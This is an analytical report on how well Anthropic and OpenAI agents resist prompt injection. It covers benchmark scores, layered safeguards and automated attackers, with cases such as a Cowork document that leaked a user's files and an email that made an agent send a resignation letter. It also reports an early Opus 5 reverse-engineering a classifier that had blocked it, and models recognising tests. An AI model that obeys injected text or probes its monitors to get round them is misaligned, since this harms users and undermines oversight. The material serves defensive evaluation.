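### How far the comparison can be trusted

The benchmark is static, which favors new models. In the first competition, attacks found on weaker models mostly failed when replayed on stronger ones. If no target was as resistant as Opus 5, the benchmark will contain few attacks that can beat it, and a low score will partly reflect that nobody had yet tried to attack that model. In Anthropic's own coding tests, an adaptive attacker succeeded in most of its attempts on Opus 5 when the model had no added safeguards.

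Models targeted in the competition have the opposite problem, because participants tailored attacks to them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 were among the targets, and Anthropic warns that their scores are not directly comparable with other models' scores. For example, about 67 of the 2,679 attacks replayed from the 2025 competition worked on Opus 4.5, and at least 22 of those were among the 44 that participants had developed against it. Without those 44 attacks, its rate would have been about a third lower. In September, Anthropic dealt with the problem by leaving out models that had been targets.

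Safeguards also differed in July. The Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while the other models ran on their public services, which may have included some. Any such safeguards would have helped the other models, so this difference can't explain Claude's lead. But it does mean that neither set of results predicts how a particular product will do.

The September setup differed from the earlier ones because Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its standard blocking classifiers on. When a classifier flags a request as possibly related to hacking, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, including about half of its coding runs, so part of Fable 5.1's score reflects Opus 4.8's answers. Anthropic found almost the same attack success rate whichever model answered, 0.06% for Opus 4.8 and 0.07% for Fable 5.1. But the switches were concentrated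 in coding, so the two rates come largely from different tasks.

Very low rates are also uncertain because they are based on very few successes. Gray Swan ran 7,124 trials on Fable 5.1, about four for each attack, and the attack succeeded in five of them. With so few successes, the true rate could be as low as a third of the measured rate or more than twice as high. The gap between Fable 5.1 and most rivals is much too large to be due to chance, but the order of the best Claude models is less certain.

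Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It proposed the original competition, helped develop the benchmark and published the comparison with its competitors. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks that had succeeded against its own models, for use in research. If Gray Swan did the same in later rounds, developers could train new models on attacks that also appear in the benchmark, and a low score would be weaker evidence that a model resists unfamiliar attacks.

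Outsiders can't easily check the scores. Gray Swan released the test environment but only 95 attacks, all of which had beaten Qwen and failed on every closed model. This keeps dangerous attacks from criminals but leaves other researchers without the attacks that matter most. Developers' own publications don't solve the problem. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic, unlike other developers, separated its prompt injection results by surface, and OpenAI publishes figures from different tests.

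The best evidence for Claude's lead comes from a one-week contest in which attackers did not know the names of the models they were attacking. The contest used 11 new scenarios, and Anthropic reported the results in June 2026. Attackers succeeded in 0.19% of attempts against each of Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, compared with 3.08% against GPT-5.5 and 6.66% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gray Swan and Anthropic organized this contest too, so it is not independent. But participants could adapt their attacks to each model, and hiding the names prevented them from going easier on a favored vendor. These results and the similar ranking in the 2025 competition make it likely that Claude models are harder to hijack than most rivals. The exact ratios, such as the tenfold gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, are much less certain.

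### How the previous benchmark wore out

Before the IPI benchmark, Anthropic used Agent Red Teaming (ART). In November 2025, ART still showed clear differences in how well models resisted attacks. Opus 4.5 had a 63.0% attack success rate within a hundred attempts, and The Decoder reported rates as high as 92% for competing models.

There was less room for improvement on indirect injection alone, where Opus 4.5 was already at 16.5%, but later Claude models did better still. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's external benchmark. Later that month, Anthropic wrote that Claude models had scored near the maximum on ART for several releases and that it would stop using ART as its main benchmark. By July it had retired ART completely.

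A benchmark in this state can still identify a bad model, but it can't show how good the best ones are. A model that resists every attacker and one that resists only the attacks written for ART would both score close to zero, so a buyer could not tell them apart. ART's attacks came from contests against older models, and developers have had time to train against similar attacks. ART also covered only tool use, so even a perfect score gave no information about coding or computer use.

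The IPI benchmark could saturate in the same way, and Fable 5.1 already scores so well that the benchmark can measure little further improvement. Adding new attacks helps. The attack success rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks. The new blocking classifiers may also have contributed to the increase. Still, buyers should ask which version of the benchmark produced a score, because the same model can look more than twice as vulnerable on the next version.

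Gray Swan is also changing the target of its contests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a new three-week contest, sponsored by Reflection and other developers, in which participants attack production agent harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent. The results could reflect the systems customers use more closely than any score for a model alone.

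## Anthropic's agents: published attack rates with and without safeguards

Gray Swan's benchmark mostly measures models without the safeguards that surround them in products. Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser, coding and desktop agents both with and without safeguards, which shows how much protection the safeguards add. But Anthropic has changed its browser test several times, so a change in the rate between releases may be due more to the test than to the model.

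### A browser test that kept changing

Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Claude read pages, click and type in the user's browser. It began as a research preview in 2025. That November, Anthropic opened it to all Max subscribers and compared the preview's safeguards with new ones. The attacker was a program that tried and combined known injection techniques, making 100 attempts in each environment. The rates are shares of the attacks that the model encountered.

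Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. With the preview's safeguards the rate was 7.6%, a difference that could easily be chance in samples of two or three thousand attempts. Anthropic then improved the classifiers that scan untrusted content and the way the system steers the model after a detection, and the new safeguards cut the rate to 1.4%. On three older models, the preview's safeguards stopped less than a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while the new ones stopped at least 80%. People who used the preview therefore got most of their protection from the model itself.

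In February 2026, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 6.40% for Opus 4.5 on the test with 389 scenarios. By May it was using 129 environments with attacks by professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. VentureBeat reported the result for Opus 4.8 in *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. The attacks had probably become much stronger since November, so the rise from 8.0% to 31.5% doesn't show that Claude had become four times easier to hijack. The newer attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time against Sonnet 4.6, while the November attacker succeeded 13.8% of the time against Sonnet 4.5.

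After Anthropic changed the safeguards, the number of successful attacks on Opus 4.8 fell from about six in 1,290 attempts (0.5%) to one. In July, Anthropic described the test as running inside Claude Cowork, its agent for office work on the user's own files, and called the safeguards auto mode. Its rates for older models were identical to those it published in June, so it probably reused the earlier results.

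| Date | What changed | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2026 | 129 environments, red-teamers' attacks, ten attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| June 2026 | new safeguards | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | runs in Cowork with auto mode | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |

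All rates in the table are per attempt. The fall from 31.5% to 3.70% probably reflects a real improvement in the model, since the environments and the number of attempts stayed the same. The November figures come from a different test, so they can't be used to extend that trend backward.

### Auto mode

Auto mode checks both what the agent reads and what it does. When a tool returns a web page or a file, detectors that Anthropic calls probes inspect it before the model acts on it. When the model tries to call a tool, a separate classifier allows or blocks the call. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to send the user's invoices to a stranger. If the probes miss the instruction and the model follows it, the classifier can still block the tool call that would send the invoices.

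In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the classifier is a language model. Sonnet 5 checks the tool calls when Opus 5 does the work, according to *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026). Sonnet 5 receives the calls but not what the tools return, so an injection on a web page can't reach it directly. Google's critic in Chrome uses the same principle. The classifier rates how severe each action is, and a fixed rule requires it to block attempts to send data out. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on August 14, 2026.

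The classifier doesn't protect against attacks that need no dangerous action. The supplier who hides a line of praise in an email only wants a misleading summary, which the model can write without a tool call. Only the probes and the model's own training can stop that attack.

### What the zero for Opus 5 covers

Anthropic reports in its Opus 5 system card that no attack succeeded in any of 129 environments with auto mode on. It kept these environments out of the model's training and chose them so that the agent always saw the attack, either in a screenshot or in the text of a page. A program checked whether each attack achieved its goal.

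| Model | Attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts, auto mode | Scenarios, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, with thinking | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |
| Opus 5, without thinking | 4.30% | 15 | 0% | 0 |
| Opus 4.8, with thinking | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% | 1 |
| Opus 4.8, without thinking | 17.8% | 60 | 0.08% | 1 |
| Sonnet 5, with thinking | 0.93% | 9 | 0% | 0 |
| Sonnet 5, without thinking | 1.01% | 7 | 0% | 0 |
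| Mythos 5, with thinking | 29.7% | 71 | 0% | 0 |

Opus 5's zero depends heavily on auto mode. Mythos 5 also scored zero with auto mode, although attackers hijacked it in more than half of the scenarios without safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* nevertheless credits the zero to the model. For a developer who builds a browser agent on Opus 5 without auto mode, the 3.70% is the figure to plan with. Even with auto mode, no successes in 1,290 attempts doesn't prove that the true rate is zero.

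The browser test may not have included attacks tailored to auto mode. Anthropic calls the test adaptive, but it describes environments that already contain high-quality attacks and doesn't report that the red-teamers revised them after auto mode blocked them. Nasr and colleagues found that detectors that stopped every prepared attack failed once an attacker could work on them directly. The browser test is therefore good evidence that auto mode stops strong existing attacks, but weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who studies it.

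The table gives no attack rate for Cowork with auto mode off, which is how many customers use it. Anthropic writes that Cowork never runs without safeguards, because the probes are always on. These customers have the probes but not the classifier, so their rate should lie between the two that Anthropic published, which for Mythos 5 are 0% and 29.7%.

Mythos 5 was more capable than Sonnet 5, but attacks on it succeeded about 32 times as often in the browser test. It also did much worse in that test than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which had an attack success rate of 5.9%. However, Anthropic had reported in the Mythos 5 system card that the model achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's external benchmark. A model's record on one surface is therefore a poor guide to its record on another, and a customer who upgrades to a stronger model could become easier to attack.

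Each attempted attack was four times as likely to succeed against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5. But the two models are about equally safe against an attacker who can try ten times, since attacks succeeded at least once in 11 scenarios for Opus 5 and nine for Sonnet 5. The per-attempt gap is larger because attacks that worked on Opus 5 tended to work repeatedly, on average in more than four of the ten attempts.

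Opus 5 had the lowest attack rates of Anthropic's models on Gray Swan's benchmark and in the desktop test below, but without safeguards, Sonnet 5 had lower rates in the browser and coding tests. The comment by Anthropic's Boris Cherny that Opus 5 is "our least prompt injectable model yet", reposted by Willison (2026), is therefore not true of every test. In the system card, Anthropic more carefully calls Opus 5 its most robust "Opus-class" model.

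### Coding and desktop agents against 200 attempts

Anthropic tests coding and computer use with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attack tool, which makes 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 desktop scenarios. The only safeguards in this comparison are the probes. The table shows results with extended thinking, first as the share of attempts that succeeded and then as the number of scenarios with at least one success.

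| Model | Coding | Coding, probes on | Desktop | Desktop, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 2.09%, 15 of 40 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 5.11%, 8 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 7 of 40 | 0.09%, 5 of 40 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 1.46%, 4 of 14 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 8 of 40 | 0.41%, 11 of 40 | 0.82%, 4 of 14 | 0.46%, 3 of 14 |

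The coding result for Opus 5 looks much better when measured per attempt than per scenario. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. About 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded (0.56%), but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%).

Shade's 45 successes were concentrated in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If all 40 had been equally vulnerable, the successes would have been spread across about 27 of them. About 1.7% of attempts succeeded in the 13 scenarios that Shade broke, while all 200 attempts failed in each of the others.

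The desktop test is a more extreme case. All of the roughly 15 successes against Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios. Shade succeeded in about 7.5% of attempts there and never in the other 13, so the 0.54% average doesn't match the rate in any scenario. The result is also weak evidence about desktop tasks in general, because the test had few scenarios and a second vulnerable one would have doubled the number that Shade broke.

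The probes stopped about 70% of successful coding attacks on three of the models but made almost no difference to Mythos 5, where the number of broken scenarios rose from eight to 11, presumably by chance. They stopped only 28% of successful desktop attacks on Opus 4.8 and 35% on Sonnet 5. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that the injection in a screenshot is part of an image, which may make it harder for a probe to detect.

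Extended thinking had no consistent effect. It cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. An operator who turns it on for safety would need to know whether the agent works in coding or the browser.

The coding test has changed over time, too. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment in February 2026, while on the desktop a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded in 11 of 14 desktop scenarios (78.6%) without safeguards and eight (57.1%) with them. The higher coding attack rate for Opus 4.8 probably reflects an improvement in Gray Swan's attacker rather than a collapse in coding security.

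### Do the two layers fail independently?

Anthropic writes that the probes act on incoming data and the classifier on outgoing actions "so that the two layers fail independently". If this is true in the statistical sense, it is very valuable. Let a be the share of otherwise successful attacks that get past the probes, and b the share that get past the classifier. If the failures are independent, the share that gets past both is

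a × b.

If the probes and the classifier each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get through. If both miss the same attacks, 10% get through, as many as with one layer alone. Any rate in between is also possible.

The published rates aren't enough to tell which case applies. In the browser test, about 406 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards and one succeeded with auto mode, so the safeguards missed roughly 0.25% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Two independent layers that each missed 5% would produce that result, and so would one layer that missed 0.25% paired with another that caught nothing. To find out, Anthropic would have to run the same attacks with the probes alone and with the classifier alone, and compare the attacks that each one missed. The coding and desktop tables give safeguarded rates only for the probes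 alone, and the browser table gives them only for both layers together.

The design gives some grounds for optimism because the classifier in Claude Code never reads the web page, so text written to fool the probes can't fool the classifier in the same way. But some attacks could fool both for a shared reason. In AutoDojo's altered bill, no sentence looks like a command, so a probe has little to flag. The user asked the agent to pay a bill, so a classifier that sees only the payment has little reason to block it.

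An attacker who has hijacked the model can also indirectly influence what the classifier reads, because the model writes the tool calls. During Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Opus 5, a classifier wrongly blocked an early version of the model. The model then ran the classifier locally and tested parts of its input until it found what had triggered the block. It was trying to finish a user's task, and Anthropic saw attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Still, an agent that responds to a block by looking for what triggered it could do the same for an attacker.

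In the 2025 browser extension, an attack could also succeed after the probes detected it. A detection changed how the system guided the model, but the model still had to respond correctly.

### Is the test harsher than reality?

Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests overstate the danger because the test attacker can optimize against the scenarios and try each one many times, whereas a real attacker doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with every attempt. The browser test also favors the attacker because its agent always sees the injection, while a real agent may never scroll to it. In AutoDojo, attackers with little information did far worse than those who could tailor an injection to one scenario, which supports Anthropic's argument.

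The argument is weaker for products that anyone can buy, because an attacker can practice on their own account before targeting a victim. Anthropic might notice the practice, but the victim's security team would not.

An attacker can also spread attempts across many victims. If 10,000 agents read a poisoned web page and the attack works on one in a thousand, the attacker hijacks about ten of them without retrying. The expected number of victims is then the per-attempt success rate times the number of agents that read the page.

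The coding test is in one respect easier to pass than Anthropic's description suggests. Shade optimized its attacks against earlier models and then transferred them to Opus 5, so the attacks were well tuned to the scenarios but not adapted to the model. The desktop attacker, by contrast, optimized directly against the test cases.

A live contest avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 gives results by surface for the one-week bug bounty, in which model names were hidden. Of the 11 scenarios, four covered coding, four covered tool use and three covered computer use. The Claude models ran with high thinking effort and without product safeguards. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

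| Model | Coding | Tool use | Computer use | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.1% | 0.35% | 0.07% | 0.19% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.41% | 0% | 0.07% | 0.19% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 0.83% | 0.45% | 1.41% |

Opus 4.8 looks far safer here than against Shade, which succeeded in about 7% of attempts in both coding and computer use. This supports Anthropic's view that its automated tests are harsher than a week of attacks by skilled people. However, the two tests used different scenarios and counted attempts differently. Human participants, unlike Shade, could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, so a reliable attack counted as one success, while every failed attempt before it also counted.

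Anthropic also doesn't report in how many of the 11 scenarios at least one attack succeeded. Even at a rate of 0.19%, that could have happened in a large share of them. In Gray Swan's 2025 competition, attacks on Opus 4.5 rarely worked but still succeeded at least once in more than a third of the scenarios.

The bounty had no separate browser category and didn't include Mythos 5, which Anthropic had withdrawn after a US export control directive. Mythos 5 in the browser had one of the highest attack rates in Anthropic's own tests. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, it was still setting up a bounty for that model, and its published figures for Opus 5 came from prepared attacks and from Shade, not from people attacking the model live.

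### Stealing files through Cowork

In January 2026, within days of Cowork's release, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated that hidden instructions in a document could make the agent send a user's files to an attacker. The user had given Cowork access to a folder and asked it to work with the document. Cowork then uploaded a file from the folder without asking for approval. VentureBeat later cited the case in its coverage of Anthropic's attack rates.

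Anthropic had tried to prevent this with external enforcement. Cowork ran in a virtual machine that blocked connections to most outside sites but had to allow Anthropic's own service. The attacker's instructions included a key to the attacker's account with that service, and Cowork used the key to upload the file there. EchoLeak had exploited a similar gap, because Copilot's page allowed connections to a Microsoft service that would forward data to anyone. In both cases, the rule restricted which company could receive the data but not whose account or server it could end up in.

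PromptArmor's demonstration gives no attack success rate, so it can't contradict Anthropic's tables. It also predates the safeguards that Anthropic tested in June and July. But it showed that the system accepted a key that wasn't the user's, a weakness that a success rate for the model wouldn't reveal. Rejecting any key but the user's own would have blocked this route even after the model obeyed the attacker, whereas a lower success rate would only have made the theft less likely.

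Anthropic had advised Cowork's users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate an injection. Willison objected that it was unfair to expect this of non-programmers. His criticism is stronger for agents that take on longer tasks, because people delegate work to Cowork so that they don't have to watch it.

### The newest models, and what the rates leave out

In September 2026, Anthropic changed its injection tests again for Fable 5.1 to count the answers that Opus 4.8 gives when a blocking classifier intervenes. This makes the rates more realistic for customers but harder to compare with earlier ones. Opus 4.8 had the highest attack rate of the four models in the July browser comparison, so switching to it without safeguards could make the agent easier to hijack.

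Later that month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described the new model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. In the system card, Anthropic adds two qualifications that the announcement omits. It claims only that Opus 5.5 performed similarly or better on every injection test reported there, and it cautions that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

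The newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. If those safeguards can redirect a request to another model, as Fable 5.1's did, an injection rate measured on one product may not apply to the other.

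Anthropic's injection tables also give neither utility nor a false positive rate for auto mode, so a reader can't tell how many legitimate actions the classifier blocked to reach zero successful attacks. Greater resistance may bring more false alarms. Anthropic's staff complained that Sonnet 5, the most resistant model in the browser test, was too quick to suspect prompt injection. Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened or whether it interrupted real work.

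cheema (2026), an outside critic, argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic barely estimates how much, or in which direction, a model's behavior changes when it thinks it is being tested. The piece cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice in 43% of behavioral audits, compared with 32% for Opus 5.

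Those audits looked for misaligned behavior, not vulnerability to injections, so their percentages don't apply to injection tests. But injection tests could have the same problem. If a model recognizes a simulated web page as a test, it may be less likely to follow injected instructions there than on a real site, which would make the measured attack success rate too low. Anthropic could check this by comparing attack success rates between runs in which the model seemed to recognize the test and runs in which it didn't.

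## OpenAI's ChatGPT agents: automated attack testing and changing claims

Anthropic kept changing its browser test but published attack success rates for each version. OpenAI has described in detail how it attacks and retrains its browser agent, but that description includes no attack success rate. OpenAI publishes scores for its models in system cards, but those tests have also changed, partly because newer models scored almost perfectly on the old ones.

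### Ranking instructions by their source

OpenAI's oldest published mitigation is training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which gives some text more authority than other text. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the developer's system message highest, then the user's messages, then text returned by tools, such as web pages. OpenAI now also separates its own platform rules from the developer's instructions, which makes four main levels: system, developer, user and tool.

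A model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, a developer's car sales assistant should answer in Spanish if a user asks, but it should ignore or refuse an instruction to sell a car for a dollar. To teach compliance, the researchers split requests into parts, placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. To teach resistance, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the conflicting instruction. For web pages, they simplified the problem by treating every instruction on a page as one to ignore.

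Wallace and colleagues reported that the training made GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 63% more robust, but that figure comes from attempts to extract the developer's system message, not from indirect prompt injection. The gain was at most 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than browsing. These tests were static. The trained model also refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working. Jia and colleagues found that a simple attack worked against GPT-4o mini, a later model with this training.

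The hierarchy also depends on the software around the model to label each piece of text with the right source. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that if an outsider's text receives a privileged label, a trained model gives it more influence. Some attacks therefore forge the formatting that marks a system or user message.

### Atlas and its automated attacker

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that users demonstrated injections against it within days. OpenAI offered a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and a Watch Mode meant to keep the user attentive on sensitive sites.

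OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that the company trained with reinforcement learning. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the injection several times before submitting a final version. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over them.

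OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that still work and uses records of them to improve the monitoring and instructions around the agent. This is closer to what Nasr and colleagues recommended than training on a fixed set of attacks would be, because the attacker keeps producing new ones. By the time of the December post, OpenAI had given all Atlas users a retrained model.

In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker put a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI writes in the same post that its agents should ask for confirmation before sending an email, but doesn't explain why this didn't prevent the letter from being sent. One possible reason is that the confirmation rule relies on the model. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI puts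 its confirmation policy in the system message and trains the model to follow it. An attacker who has hijacked the model may also be able to stop it from asking for confirmation.

The post gives no attack success rate for Atlas before or after the update, and no count of the attacks found. It shows that at least one serious attack worked and that OpenAI responded, but not whether the retrained agent resists half of such attacks or nearly all of them.

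OpenAI also wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder called the comparison with scams misleading. One difference is that an injection that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many others, whereas people vary in which scams they fall for. OpenAI advised users to stay logged out where possible, check confirmation requests and give narrow instructions. Narrow instructions have some experimental support, since AutoDojo's attacks worked more often when users made vague requests.

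### The 50% figure and the link check

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) described prompt injection as a form of social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away access or information. OpenAI wrote that the most effective real attacks had come to resemble a plausible message from a colleague. A detector that screens incoming text usually misses such attacks because it would have to recognize a lie without knowing the context.

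The post illustrates this with an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looked like a follow-up on a company restructuring and claimed that the reader's assistant had permission to look up an employee's details and submit them to a supposed compliance system. OpenAI writes that the attack worked 50% of the time in testing.

The 50% is therefore the success rate of one email with one user request. The user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might explain the new employee process, which gave the agent a reason to follow the email's instructions. OpenAI doesn't state the number of trials, the model or the safeguards in place. The figure shows a well-written email could be dangerous to ChatGPT in 2025. It doesn't mean half of all injections succeed, and it can't be compared with a benchmark average.

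OpenAI responded by limiting what a manipulated agent can do, using source-sink analysis from ordinary software security. A source is a way for the attacker to influence the system, such as an email, and a sink is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as opening a link. An attack needs both, so the developer can block it at the sink even if the email has manipulated the model.

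A check called Safe Url does this for links. It looks for cases where the agent is about to send a third party information from the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI applies the check to page visits in Atlas and to searches and page visits in its Deep Research feature.

Copilot's image rule failed in EchoLeak because it approved destinations without checking what the URL contained. Safe Url checks the information being sent, which should close part of that gap. But it has to recognize the information even after the model has reworded or encoded it, and OpenAI's post gives neither a detection rate nor a false positive rate. Safe Url also covers only leaks, so even when working correctly it would not have stopped the resignation letter, which contained no secret.

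### From 0.998 to 0.963 and back

OpenAI's system cards give robustness scores, where higher is better. Each score is probably the share of attacks resisted, so subtracting it from 1 would give the attack success rate. For several releases, the main prompt injection test used known attacks placed in connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as a user's email. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) added results for stronger attacks on search and function-calling (the model's use of outside tools).

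| Model | Connectors, score | Connectors, attack success rate | Search and function-calling, attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.649 | 35.1% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.971 | 2.9% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.998 | 0.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 0.963 | 3.7% | not reported |
| GPT-5.5, July 2026 | 1.000 | 0.0% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.0% | 9.0% |

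Attacks on GPT-5.5, which scored 0.963, succeeded more than fifteen times as often as attacks on its predecessor, which scored 0.998. In the card's injection section, OpenAI didn't comment on the drop. By July a later version of GPT-5.5 scored 1.000. OpenAI updates its models after release and warns that the scores for older models come from recent versions of them, so a customer may not be using the version that was tested.

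In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz objected that 99.8% was too high for a realistic test and that OpenAI hadn't described what it measured. The July results support the first objection. GPT-5.4 Thinking resisted almost every attack in the connector test but failed against 30% of the stronger ones. A buyer who saw only the 0.998 connector score would have badly underestimated the risk. OpenAI retired both tests in September because recent models had saturated them.

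### GPT-Red and the gap between direct and indirect attacks

The replacement uses a stronger attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained through self-play against a group of defending models that learn at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward when its attack works, and the defenders earn one when they resist the attack and finish their original task.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on GPT-5.1 in a copy of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut a price to 50 cents, offer a new item worth over $100 for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. This is evidence that attackers can practice on a copy and then succeed against a system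 whose details they don't fully know.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and its successors, and now reports how often GPT-Red succeeds against them in a single attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the scores for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Direct, score | Direct, attack success rate | Indirect, score | Indirect, attack success rate |
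|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.95% | 0.05% | 96.23% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.99% | 0.01% | 99.79% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.99% | 0.01% | 97.13% | 2.87% |

The GPT-6 Sol figures are less certain because they come from a news article, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If they are right, indirect attacks succeed about 14 times as often on GPT-6 Sol as on Astra, so a company that chooses Sol, the cheaper GPT-6 model, can't rely on Astra's score. The success rate on GPT-6 Sol would also be only about a quarter lower than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

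Indirect attacks succeed more often on all three models, probably because a direct attack usually creates an obvious conflict, such as a user demanding a password that the developer has told the model to keep secret. An agent reading a web page has to use the page to do its job, so an attacker can present a harmful action as part of that job. The 2024 rule to ignore every instruction on a page is too strict for an agent that must fill in forms or follow a link marked as the next step. The two tests use different scenarios, so the gap between their results doesn't measure exactly how much harder indirect attacks are to resist.

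The indirect score matters more for users of agents. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as the act of a third party, so by that definition the 99.99% figure doesn't measure it.

Another weakness of Astra's 0.21% is that OpenAI trained the model against the same kind of attacker it used in the test. The scenarios may be new to the model, but GPT-Red's attack patterns are probably familiar. For its static jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data, but it describes no similar precaution for the injection test.

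### The outside test and the comparison with Opus 5

Gray Swan's benchmark is a partial check because its attacks come from human contests. OpenAI reports that attacks succeeded in 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts per scenario. The test used 1,810 prepared attacks across coding, tool use and computer use, with Astra's safeguards switched on.

From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the attack success rate fell about 18-fold against GPT-Red but only threefold against Gray Swan's attacks. Some of the difference arises because the Gray Swan test counts success within 15 attempts instead of one. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, GPT-Red's rates would imply 44% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3% for Astra within 15 attempts, still a 14-fold drop. This calculation is rough because scenarios differ in difficulty, but it suggests that training against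 GPT-Red protects best against GPT-Red, and that Astra's 8.5% rate against Gray Swan is safer to plan around than its 0.21% rate against GPT-Red.

The text of OpenAI's card compares Astra only with GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Anthropic published a corresponding rate of 4.8% for Claude Opus 5, from a version of the benchmark with 1,804 attacks and 37 scenarios. If OpenAI's version has about as many scenarios, Astra's 8.5% equals roughly three scenarios in which attacks always succeed, and Opus 5's 4.8% equals roughly two. One or two unusually weak scenarios could therefore account for the whole difference. The companies also used different safeguards. Opus 5 may well be harder to hijack than Astra, but these two rates are weak evidence for that. They are better evidence that OpenAI has nearly caught up, since GPT-5.6 Sol was far behind.

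### Always-on agents and the limits of a single score

At the end of September, OpenAI launched dots, agents based on Astra that keep working in the background and read new email as it arrives. In one test, OpenAI gave the agent 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks written by GPT-Red, and repeated this 100 times. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. Seeing so many attacks in one inbox might make an agent unusually suspicious, but a second test avoided this problem by using a fresh copy of the agent for each attempt. GPT-Red had information about the agent's tools and confirmation policy, and revised one email at a time. All 2,638 attempts, made in 100 separate series, failed.

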